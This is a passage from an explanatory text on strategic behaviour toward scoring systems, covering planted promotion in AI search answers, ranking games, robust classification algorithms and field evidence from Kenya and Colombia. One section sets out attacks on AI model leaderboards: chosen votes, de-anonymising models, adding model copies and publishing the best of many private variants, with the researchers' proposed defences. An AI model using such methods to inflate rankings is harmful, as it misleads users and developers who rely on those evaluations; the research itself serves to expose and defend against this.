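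Planted comments are harder for Google to deal with than spam sites. Google can demote a site that exists to spam, but a Reddit thread with one planted recommendation may also contain fifty honest ones. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Zhang and colleagues to show why enforcement at the source is difficult.

### Ordinary marketing and the case for disclosure

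Businesses have always described their products favourably, and nobody expects their websites to be neutral. A firm that sells GEO services can therefore fairly call much of its work ordinary marketing.

But readers can discount a claim only if they know who made it. An AI system may repeat the baker's praise as its own advice, and that praise may come from a forum post written by a marketing firm. Wen and colleagues report that GEO firms track which outside sites AI systems cite and distribute posts there. In the United States, they note, firms must label paid advertisements, but promotion that reaches an AI answer through a review or forum post carries no label.

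One proposal is that AI search systems mark an answer when one of its sources has a commercial tie. To avoid false accusations, the system would act only on clear signs, such as an affiliate link or the tag that site owners use for sponsored links. Under the same proposal, regulators would treat undisclosed commercial influence in an answer as potentially deceptive.

Wen and colleagues argue that disclosure is needed even if, as critics say, citations already let readers check an answer. Their reasons are that readers cannot see which pages the system passed over and that its choice of pages can be unstable. When they asked seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions, each in two wordings with the same meaning, the Gemini models cited a different set of sites for the second wording every time. Better filters would not make disclosure unnecessary either, because commercial content can be accurate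 and still leave out who paid for it.

A more serious problem is that the clear signs of commercial influence come mostly from people who already disclose it. A shop that tags its sponsored links would get a label, while a marketer posing as a satisfied customer on Reddit would not. Wen and colleagues warn that firms that hide their motives can outperform those that advertise openly, and these labels could widen that advantage. They also want platforms to demote sources that hide commercial influence, but platforms often can't identify those sources from the text alone. Records of payment between firms and posters would be better evidence, and a regulator can demand them more easily than a search engine can.

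## Competition for places in a ranking

Many scorers have only a fixed number of places. A university admits a set number of students, and only one page can come first in a list of search results. One participant's success therefore reduces the others' chances, unlike in the lending example, where the bank gives a loan to everyone who reaches its threshold. Each participant's best response depends on what the others do, so the scorer has to predict the outcome of a game among them.

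Suppose the bank can make one more loan and will give it to whichever of two applicants has the higher score. Ana has a true score of 66 and Ben has 62. The loan is worth 10 to each of them, and they can buy whole points for 1 each. If neither buys any, Ana gets the loan. But Ben can pay 5 to reach 67, for a net gain of 5, and Ana can respond by paying 2 to reach 68. This continues until Ana reaches 72 at a total cost of 6. Ben would have to pay 11 to reach 73, so Ben gives up and goes back to 62. Ana then has no reason to pay for six extra points, but once Ana returns to 66, Ben can overtake again.

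A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Ana and Ben's game has no pure equilibrium, in which each settles on a definite score. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. In such a mixed equilibrium, Ana and Ben would sometimes both buy points, and one of them would get nothing for the money.

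A published cutoff can determine who gets the places. Suppose the bank can lend to 40% of all applicants and adjusts its cutoff until exactly that share qualifies. A cutoff of 60 is too low, because everyone with a true score of 50 or more would reach it. At 70, an applicant with a true score of 60 has to pay 10 to get a loan worth 10, and anyone below 60 would have to pay more than the loan is worth. The bank then lends to exactly the people who will repay, but those with true scores between 60 and 70 have to buy points, at an average cost of 5 per borrower.

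In *Strategic Ranking* (2022), Liu, Garg and Borgs study this kind of competition, in which an applicant's reward depends on their rank after everyone has made an effort. They find that some randomness in the rewards can reduce the disadvantage of applicants with fewer resources. In the lending example, applicants would pay at most 5 to reach a cutoff that gave them only a 50% chance of a loan, but the bank would then turn away some good borrowers by chance.

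### Relevance ranking when authors rewrite their pages

Most search methods are based on the probability ranking principle, which lists documents by how likely they are to be relevant. This is the best order for a fixed set of documents if all readers want the same thing and one document's relevance doesn't depend on the others. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that this order can be worse than another ranking once authors rewrite their documents in response to the ranking.

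Their counterexample has two authors and two topics, and two thirds of the searches are about the first topic, say 200 about sourdough and 100 about rye. Each author publishes one page, on sourdough, on rye or on both. Readers look only at the first result. Suppose a page on the right topic alone is worth 1 to a reader, and a page on both topics is worth 0.9 because readers have to find the part they want. Authors earn whatever their readers gain.

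Relevance ranking puts a page devoted to the topic above a mixed page, and chooses at random between equally relevant pages. The alternative ranking does the same, except that when a sourdough page competes with a mixed page for a sourdough search, it puts the mixed page first 29% of the time. The table shows what the two authors earn and the total benefit to readers.

| The two pages | Relevance ranking | Partly random ranking |
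|---|---|---|
| Sourdough and sourdough | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Sourdough and mixed | 200 + 90 = 290 | 142 + 142 = 284 |
| Sourdough and rye | 200 + 100 = 300 | 200 + 100 = 300 |
| Mixed and mixed | 135 + 135 = 270 | 135 + 135 = 270 |
| Mixed and rye | 180 + 100 = 280 | 180 + 100 = 280 |
| Rye and rye | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |

Under relevance ranking, both authors writing about sourdough is an equilibrium. An author who switched to a mixed page would win only the rye searches and earn 90, and one who switched to rye would earn 100, the same as before. Nobody serves the people searching for rye, so readers get 200 out of a possible 300. The price of anarchy, the ratio of the best possible total to the total in the worst equilibrium, is 1.5 here.

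Under the partly random ranking, an author who switches from a sourdough page to a mixed page earns 142 instead of 100, so the crowded outcome is no longer an equilibrium. If one author writes a sourdough page and the other writes a mixed page, the outcome is an equilibrium with a total of 284. In another equilibrium, both authors choose at random between these two kinds of page. The average total is then 272, which lowers the price of anarchy to 1.1.

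The random ranking's advantage comes entirely from changing what authors write. For a sourdough page and a mixed page that never change, it serves readers slightly worse, with 284 instead of 290.

Relevance ranking also has a good equilibrium in this example, with one page on each topic, but that equilibrium is fragile. If 210 searches were about sourdough and 90 about rye, each author would do best to write about sourdough whatever the other did, so both would.

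The result depends on how useful mixed pages are. If they are at most a third as useful as a dedicated page, no ranking can guarantee a price of anarchy below 1.5, so relevance ranking is as good as any by that measure. Ben Basat and colleagues also consider authors who write better about some topics than others, in which case the price of anarchy under relevance ranking can approach 2. With two authors, ranking their pages by coin toss whenever the weaker page is at least 68% as good as the stronger keeps the price of anarchy at or below 1.683.

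The model also assumes that authors gain only when readers do. But a spammer profits from any visitor, so a ranking that sometimes promotes less relevant pages might reward spam as well as variety.

Relevance ranking can also fail to produce a stable outcome. *The Search for Stability* (2023) gives an example with two publishers in which relevance ranking has no pure equilibrium, so at least one publisher always has a reason to rewrite. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) found that an equilibrium may not exist when authors want to rank well for several queries at once, even though their model always has one for a single query.

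### What student authors imitated

Real authors rarely know the ranking formula, so they cannot calculate a best response. To see what they do instead, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues ran competitions among 52 students on an information retrieval course (*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, 2017). For each of 31 queries, five or six students wrote texts of up to 150 words and could revise them over eight rounds. High ranks earned course credit. From the second round on, the students saw how the previous round's texts had ranked, but they did not know the formula or the features it used.

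Students whose texts lost imitated the winning texts, while winners tended to leave their texts alone. In texts that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, the share of the query's words moved towards the winner's level, whether it had started lower or higher. The same happened with the other features the researchers examined, although the students did not know that the ranker used these features.

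Raifer and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this. Suppose authors believe that each feature has one ideal value, and that a text ranks lower the further it is from that value. A loser who used the query words less often than the winner can rule out using them even less, so the easiest change that might win is to move closer to the winner's text. The researchers proved that imitating the winner in this way minimizes an author's worst-case regret, the gap between what the author earns and what they could have earned by knowing the formula. The actual ranker was more complicated, but the students behaved much as if it worked this way.

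Software could often predict the next winner using only how the texts had changed and how closely they resembled the last winner. When a previous loser won, the software picked the right text about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random guess.

If everyone copies the leader, readers get several versions of the same page, as with the two sourdough pages. The competition may understate this effect because its organizers ranked exact copies last and used a formula that rewarded texts that differed from an example given to all competitors.

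### When participants affect one another's costs

Participants can affect each other even if the number of places is unlimited. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, return to the example of parents who buy books to impress an admissions office. If every parent does this, the price of books rises. A university may not notice one applicant who exaggerates their class rank, but if many claim to be top of the class, it may audit them all. Economists call such side effects on other people externalities.

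In this model, participant $i$ has the utility

$$u_i=\mathrm{value}(\hat{x}_i;f)-\mathrm{cost}(x_i,\hat{x}_i)-\sum_{j\ne i}t_{ij}$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the harm that participant $i$ suffers because of participant $j$. Hossain and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one pure equilibrium, and that a computer can find it efficiently, under three main conditions. The cost grows with the square of the change, any two participants harm each other equally, and the total harm is a smooth, convex function of everyone's changes. Convex means that the harm rises at least as fast with each further step as with the one before.

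For example, suppose an applicant gains 12 in utility for each added point but loses $m^2$ for adding $m$ points. A lone applicant would add 6 points. Now suppose two applicants add $m_1$ and $m_2$ points, and the bank's checks become more burdensome as the total rises, which lowers each applicant's utility by a further $(m_1+m_2)^2$. If the second applicant adds 2 points, the first has a utility of $12m_1-m_1^2-(m_1+2)^2$, which is highest at $m_1=2$. By symmetry, it is an equilibrium for both to add 2 points.

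It is the only one because a single function describes both applicants' incentives:

$$\Phi(m_1,m_2)=12(m_1+m_2)-m_1^2-m_2^2-(m_1+m_2)^2$$

When either applicant changes their own $m$, this function and that applicant's utility change by exactly the same amount. The function's graph is a smooth hill with one peak, at $m_1=m_2=2$. At any other point, at least one applicant can gain by changing their own $m$.

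A single equilibrium helps the scorer because each candidate rule then leads to one predictable set of responses. Hossain and colleagues prove that a scorer with enough sample data can learn a rule that works nearly as well as possible on new groups, even if the number of participants varies. The scorer must know the costs and the externalities.

These guarantees do not cover Ana and Ben, because the model requires the benefit to change smoothly and overtaking a rival makes it jump from 0 to 10. The model also assumes that each participant's score depends only on their own features, so it suits audits and rising prices better than a race for first place.

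### How AI leaderboards rate models

Developers of AI models compete for places on public leaderboards, which influence customers, investors and the press. One of the best known is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $A$ a strength $\xi_A$ and assumes that

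$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A}+e^{\xi_B}}$$

Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to the chess rating scale. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead over its opponent should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 15-point lead about 52%.

Beating a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one. Votes between two other models can also change its rating, because they change the estimated strength of its opponents.

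### Influencing the votes and the prompts

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how far an attacker could raise a chosen model's rank. They simulated several attacks using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models.

| What the attacker adds | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 votes, each chosen by recalculating the ratings | 20 places |
| Up to 10,000 votes, chosen by a simple rule | 15 places |
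| Up to 10,000 prompts on which the model does well | 15 places |
| Ten copies of another model | 15 places |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | 45 places |

The simple rule is to vote for the chosen model whenever it appears, and otherwise for the worse of the two. This lowers the ratings of strong rivals by giving wins to models too weak to compete with the chosen one. The rule put 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the method that recalculates ratings.

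To vote this way, attackers have to recognize the anonymous models. For models whose internals are public, the researchers calculated how likely each one was to have written a given answer, and were right more than 80% of the time. For closed models, they compared the answer with one they got directly from the model, and were right about 40–50% of the time.

An attacker can raise a model's rank without dishonest votes by choosing prompts in an area where the model does unusually well and voting for whichever answer is better. In a simulation, prompts in Hungarian raised the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. The simulation probably exaggerates such gains, because it used each model's best language from about 40, some with as few as 20 votes, and then added copies of those same results. Copying preserves lucky wins that would average out over thousands of new contests.

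Adding copies of another model is like using false identities in a link farm. The best model to copy usually loses to the model being promoted but beats that model's rivals. The attack works because some models do better against particular opponents than their ratings predict. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a single number describes each model's strength, and if that were true, the extra contests would not systematically change the ratings. Most rises were between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th.

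Fleisig and colleagues did not test these attacks on the live site. In their data, a rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. They found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes cast, so the same rise might take about 100,000 votes on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the test data and easier to manipulate.

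They suggest that operators verify voters' accounts, look for people whose votes always help one model, and stop visitors from viewing many contests without voting. Giving equal weight to different groups of prompts would limit the effect of a large number of Hungarian prompts. They also tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It reduced the largest rise due to added copies from 15 places to eight, but the average possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

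### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also get too high a rating from honest votes by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some developers do this. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

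Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1200. A limited number of votes gives each measured rating some random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one variant is as likely to come out too low as too high, but the chance that all ten come out too low is only 1 in 1,024. If the noise is independent and follows a normal distribution, the best of $N$ variants exceeds its true rating on average by

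$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $z$. With $\sigma=10$, this is 5.6 points for two variants, 15.4 for ten and about 20 for 27. The developer with ten variants therefore publishes a rating of about 1215 for a model that deserves 1200.

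Noise of this size is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if these are the usual 95% intervals. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

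The paper's simulation is harder to interpret. The summary of the results gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from choosing a better model.

LMArena's operators rejected the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that any developer may test variants and that the policy was public. According to The Decoder, they considered such tests a legitimate way to find out which variant people prefer, and "a positive thing" if the tests help developers meet those preferences.

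The operators are right that choosing the best of several different variants can give users a better model. But the winner's rating reflects luck as well as quality, and the effect of luck shrinks only gradually as new votes come in. If the published variant receives as many new votes as it had in testing, the average excess in the example falls from about 15 points to 8, and with nine times as many it falls to 1.5. The error is therefore largest at launch, when a high place probably brings the most publicity.

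Private tests also give developers more of Arena's prompts to learn from. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, partly because Arena showed their models more often. Arena says it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience.

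*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its competitors. They therefore have an interest in the result, but the bias in the example follows from the arithmetic alone.

The bias is smaller if the noise in the variants' scores is correlated. On a leaderboard with fixed questions, versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study how this affects the evidence for a developer's lead. If the noise in each pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the average excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho=0.56$, one of their illustrative values, ten variants gain about 10 points instead of 15. The noise is probably less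 correlated on Arena, since visitors judge the variants on different prompts.

Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions. In 391 pairs, the score gap was too small to show which model was better, even if neither developer had tested any hidden variants. The evidence that the top model was better than its nearest rival was stronger. It would still hold if the top model had been chosen as the best of 13 variants, at every correlation they considered, but not if it had been chosen as the best of 20 at a correlation of 0.56.

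### What the operators have changed

The first changes followed the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta had entered a version customized to appeal to human voters, which differed from the public release. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were updating their policies.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires developers who want a score before release to confirm in writing that they intend to release the identical model. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers must also give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days. The 30 April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

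Arena has also published its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check the results. Since July 2025 it has logged every change of method in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In one recent entry, it explains a new way of scoring how reliably models use a computer's command line, a change that moved many models up or down the ranking.

The rule about identical models prevents a developer from winning with one model and releasing another, but a developer can still test ten variants and release the best one exactly as tested, so the winning score still includes some luck. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. With three equally good variants, a developer who could hide the two lower scores would still gain about 8 points on average.

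Yang and Chen suggest asking developers how many candidates they had and requesting a record that shows they fixed the list before seeing any results. A leaderboard can also score the chosen model on new data. If Arena counted only the votes cast after a developer had committed to one variant, the model in the example would score 1200 on average, no matter how many other variants the developer had tried.

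## How a scorer can plan for the response

A scorer who knows what participants want and how hard it is for them to change their features can predict how they will respond to a rule before publishing it. In the lending example, the bank can work out that a threshold of 60 will admit everyone from 50 up, and publish 70 instead. Hardt and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for learning a rule from past records.

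### The game and its payoffs

The scorer publishes a rule $f$ that gives every participant a label of $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject). A participant with original features $x$ then moves to the best response

$$\Delta_f(x)=\arg\max_{\hat{x}}\ \big[f(\hat{x})-\mathrm{cost}(x,\hat{x})\big]$$

The scorer's payoff is the probability that a participant gets the right verdict after moving:

$$\Pr\big[f(\Delta_f(x))=y\big]$$

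Here $y$ is the true label for the original features. Going from $-1$ to $+1$ is worth 2, so a rejected participant changes their features exactly when it costs less than 2 to reach features that the rule accepts.

Hardt and colleagues compare each rule with the best payoff any rule could achieve in this game. That payoff can be far below the accuracy a scorer would get if nobody responded to the rule. If books were free, for example, no rule based only on book counts could do better than giving every applicant the same verdict.

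The scorer knows the costs but not everyone's true label. It has only a sample of labelled records from people who had no reason to respond, such as borrowers who applied before the bank used the score.

### Separable costs and a single threshold

The method works for separable costs, which have the form

$$\mathrm{cost}(x,\hat{x})=\max\{0,\ c_2(\hat{x})-c_1(x)\}$$

$c_2(\hat{x})$ is the cost of the features a participant ends up with, and $c_1(x)$ is the part of that cost their original features already cover. In the books example, both functions give the total price of the books in the home. Participants must also always have a zero-cost option, such as staying put. Ordinary distance is not separable, because it assigns a positive cost to every move away from the starting point.

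When costs are separable, the scorer only has to choose a single threshold. For any rule, let $s$ be the price of the cheapest features it accepts. A rejected participant who wants to get in will aim for those features, because $c_1(x)$ is the same whatever the destination. Everyone with $c_1(x)>s-2$ therefore gets in, and nobody else does. A rule that accepts all features priced at $s$ or more would admit exactly the same people, so the scorer can use it instead.

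The algorithm chooses it in four steps:

1. Calculate $c_1(x_i)$ for each past record $i$.
2. Find the highest threshold that this person would be willing to reach, which is usually $c_1(x_i)$ plus the value of acceptance. This is a candidate threshold. Add one more candidate that accepts nobody.
3. For each candidate, count the errors the rule would make on the past records if all those people had responded to it.
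4. Publish the candidate with the fewest errors.

No other thresholds need checking, because the number of errors changes only when the threshold passes the highest level that someone in the records would be willing to reach.

In the lending example, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both the score, and a loan is worth 10. Suppose the bank has records of six borrowers. Those with true scores of 35, 48 and 57 defaulted, and those with 62, 71 and 88 repaid.

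| Candidate threshold | Lowest true score that gets in | Errors in six records |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 | 3 |
| 58 | 48 | 2 |
| 67 | 57 | 1 |
| 72 | 62 | 0 |
| 81 | 71 | 1 |
| 98 | 88 | 2 |
| Accept nobody | – | 3 |

The bank publishes a cutoff of 72, which is slightly too strict because the records include nobody between 57 and 62. With more records, the cutoff approaches 70, at which exactly those with true scores of 60 or above pass.

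Hardt and colleagues also prove a formula for how many records are enough. With about 1.75 million records, the rule has a 95% probability of coming within five percentage points of the best possible accuracy. The formula is very conservative, as the six records above suggest. It holds no matter how complicated the true relation between features and labels is, because the algorithm searches for only one number.

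If participants can change their features by several methods, each with its own separable cost function, and choose the one with the lowest cost, the scorer needs a threshold for each method. Computing time then grows exponentially with the number of methods, and the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary cost functions.

### The review-spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 short posts about places listed on Apontador, half of them spam. They used 15 features and assigned a spammer's costs for changing them by hand, choosing values they call "rather arbitrary". Removing links or phone numbers, or gaining followers, had a cost of 1 for each standard deviation of change, while adding words or capital letters had a cost of only 0.1.

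To allow for mistakes in the costs, they trained the rule on one set of costs and let simulated spammers respond according to another. They compared it with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that adds up weighted features and ignores gaming. The new rule was more accurate even when spammers could change their posts only a little. A hybrid that treated the standard classifier's score as another thing that is costly to change did better still over a range of settings.

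A later test on the same data, in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021), was less favourable to the rule of Hardt and colleagues. It simulated participants whose costs were partly linear and partly based on squared distance. A standard classifier was 81% accurate when nobody responded and about 54% accurate when participants did, while guessing would give 50%. The rule of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% when costs were almost linear, but quickly fell to 50% as the squared part grew. Levanon and Rosenfeld's new method reached about 80%, but it had the advantage of being trained on the same costs that were used in the test.

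Purely linear costs are a fragile assumption. The formula adds up the costs of all the changes before setting a negative total to zero, so a saving on one feature can offset the cost of changing another. If a rule's weights don't match the costs exactly, participants can find a combination of changes that gets them accepted at zero cost.

### Training through the response

Levanon and Rosenfeld build the response into the training itself. They choose the rule that minimizes

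$$\sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\ f(\Delta_f(x_i))\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, as before. The rule appears twice, because it determines both where participants move and how the scorer judges them when they get there.

Developers normally train a model by gradient descent, which means calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusting the weights to reduce it. This is difficult when applicants respond to the model, because their best responses can change abruptly. An applicant at 59 raises their score by ten points if the bank's threshold is 69, but doesn't raise it at all if the threshold is 69.01. At almost every other threshold, a tiny change doesn't affect whether this applicant is accepted, so the gradient doesn't show which way to adjust.

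Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the jump from $-1$ to $+1$ with a smooth curve:

$$\sigma_\tau(z)=\tfrac12\sqrt{(z/\tau+1)^2+1}-\tfrac12\sqrt{(z/\tau-1)^2+1}$$

Here $z$ measures how far the participant is above or below the threshold, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the curve steeper. A simulated participant who tries to move up this curve adjusts gradually as the rule changes. The software solves for each participant's move, then calculates how that move would change if the weights changed.

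They also trained a neural network to predict bankruptcy from firms' records over up to 14 periods, assuming that a firm could manipulate only the latest period's records. The network was roughly 15 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored manipulation. With at least two periods of records, it nearly matched the accuracy possible without manipulation.

Podimata points out that the method has no theoretical guarantee, and that smoothing is often unrealistic in the situations that motivated the research, such as lending, where an applicant either gets the loan or doesn't. The simulated participants in the tests also followed a smooth curve, though a steeper one than in training.

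The software can calculate these moves only if the score is linear in the features that participants change. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* removes this restriction by restating the participant's problem as a search for the change that gains acceptance with the least effort. The participant changes nothing if that effort outweighs the benefit of acceptance. A program searches for the change, adding penalties while the result is still rejected or takes too much effort. Training then uses the total gradient, which includes both how changing a weight directly affects the verdicts and how it affects them through participants' moves.

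In tests on nine datasets with a small neural network, the method was the most accurate of four training methods on six datasets, tied for first on one and was less accurate than another method on two. It was between one and five percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on seven of the nine. On one dataset, a simpler version that left out the indirect effect reached 86% accuracy, while the full method reached only 64%. With a non-linear rule, the search may miss the easiest change for a participant to make. Real participants might find changes that the simulated ones did not, so accuracy in use could differ from these figures.

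### What changes cost

All these methods require some knowledge of costs. A scorer who knows only a range can plan for the worst case within it, as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do. Levanon and Rosenfeld tested this approach on artificial data with a cost estimate four times too high. A rule based on that estimate was 74% accurate, one that allowed for a wide range of costs was 91% accurate, and one based on the true cost was almost perfect.

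Scorers can sometimes change the costs too. A bank that counts credit cards and also issues them can make extra cards harder to get.

The best evidence on how hard it is to manipulate a score in practice comes from an experiment in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them by how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app and recruited 1,557 adults to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants cash based on how they used their phones.

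In some weeks, participants received a reward for a single action, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. These rewards show how hard each behaviour is to change. The researchers assume that each further change costs more than the last. If changing feature $k$ by $d$ units costs person $i$

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{2\gamma_i}\,d^2$$

then a reward of $\beta$ per unit leads that person to change it by $d=\gamma_i\beta/\alpha_k$. The number $\alpha_k$ measures how costly the behaviour is to change, and $\gamma_i$ measures how good the person is at gaming.

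They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.591 for outgoing calls, measured in US cents. For a person with $\gamma_i=1$, a reward of one cent per action would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but fewer than two extra calls. People also differed in skill, and those at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th. This difference damages predictions, since a scorer could subtract a shift that was the same for everybody.

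### A naive and a robust rule in the field

The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that they were high earners. Other challenges rewarded people for appearing intelligent or for being active phone users. Some participants saw the rule's weights and could use a calculator to check how each action would affect their pay, while others knew only what the app was meant to predict.

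A naive rule, fitted to behaviour before any rewards, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners sent fewer. Based on estimates of how hard this behaviour is to change, a typical person would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts. The robust rule allowed for this response and subtracted only 0.107 cents per text, which would lead to about three fewer texts. The table shows the typical error of each rule in dollars (the root mean squared error), averaged over the three kinds of challenge.

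| Situation | Naive rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, rule kept secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, rule shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

When participants could see the rule, the robust version reduced the error by 13%. It lost very little accuracy when nobody had a reason to game it.

Both rules were poor predictors, however. The typical error was larger than the average payment, which was only about $3. The rule for income used three features and explained about 2% of the variation in people's incomes. The comparison in which participants were shown the rule also uses fewer than 500 weekly results. All these figures come from the 2020 version of the study, now titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix).

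Running such an experiment for every score would be expensive. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their predictions were too low, but they correlated with the measured costs at 0.75. A scorer may therefore be able to identify the features that are easiest to game from informed guesses alone.

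### When people do not respond exactly

The Kenyan participants were far from perfect at gaming the rule. Those who tried to look like high earners without seeing the rule made about seven fewer calls and sent 14 more texts a week, the opposite of what it rewarded. Those who saw the rule changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded, making 12 more calls and sending 16 fewer texts a week. The responses varied so much that none of these averages is statistically distinguishable from zero. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) uses this experiment to question the assumption that everyone responds optimally.

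In the lending example, the choice of 70 as the threshold depends heavily on that assumption. A good borrower at 65 who doesn't know how to add points, or refuses to, gets no loan. If only a share $q$ of applicants respond, a threshold of 70 wrongly rejects $10(1-q)\%$ of all applicants, while a threshold of 60 wrongly accepts $10q\%$. The higher threshold makes fewer errors only if more than half of applicants respond.

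### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s the Colombian government began using a census of the poor to decide who qualified for social programmes such as health insurance. The census gave each household a poverty score based partly on its dwelling. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the formula.

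Similarly, when the lending bank publishes its threshold, applicants gather just on the qualifying side of it. In Colombia, though, people other than the households also manipulated scores. The break at the threshold was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. An earlier version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* also reports direct manipulation that lowered some households' scores.

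Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also quote anecdotal evidence that people hid their assets and borrowed one another's children.

Estimates of what a household must spend or give up to look poor would not have predicted this break, because an official can enter a false score without any change in the household's circumstances. A scorer planning for the response therefore also needs to know who can change the data.

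### Keeping the rule secret

The Kenyan results offer some support for keeping a scoring rule secret. Showing people the naive rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from a secret naive rule to a published robust one would raise the error by less, but still by 8%. If the secret rule later leaked, its advantage would shrink or disappear.

People also try to learn secret rules. In Germany, a campaign collected data from volunteers to work out how the credit-scoring company SCHUFA calculates its scores. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a scorer who uses a robust rule $f$ but keeps it secret, while participants respond to their own estimate $\hat{f}$. They define the price of opacity as

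$$\Pr\big[f(\Delta_{\hat{f}}(x))\neq y\big]-\Pr\big[f(\Delta_f(x))\neq y\big]$$

A scorer can decide whether to publish its rule by comparing the error rate when people respond to their estimate of the rule with the error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the first is higher, the scorer would do better to publish.

Even a small error in applicants' estimate of a secret threshold can lead to many wrong decisions. Suppose the lending bank sets a secret threshold of 70, and applicants conclude from their friends' experiences that it is 69. Those with true scores from 59 to 69 all raise their scores to exactly 69, and the bank rejects them. Those between 69 and 70 think they already qualify, so they do nothing, and the bank rejects them too. The applicants' estimate is wrong for only 1% of scores, yet the bank turns away every good borrower between 60 and 70, who make up 10% of all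 applicants. The bank would have made no errors if it had published the threshold.

Ghalme and colleagues call the affected group the enlargement set. They prove that the scorer rejects everyone in it but would have accepted them if it had published its rule. In their experiments with loan request data, the harm fell disproportionately on people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from.

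The price of opacity can also be negative. If the bank had kept a threshold of 60 secret and applicants had guessed 59, the defaulters would have bought too few points and the bank would have rejected them all. In this example, secrecy helps the bank if it has not planned for gaming but hurts it otherwise.

In Kenya, however, secrecy helped even the robust rule, whose error was $3.80 when it was secret and $4.31 when participants could see it. One likely reason is that participants who had not seen the rule had little information from which to learn it, whereas Ghalme and colleagues assume that participants can study earlier decisions. A secret rule may therefore work well at first and become harmful once people know enough to respond but not enough to respond correctly. A scorer who can predict what people will believe about the rule can plan for that response.

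### Publishing a random rule

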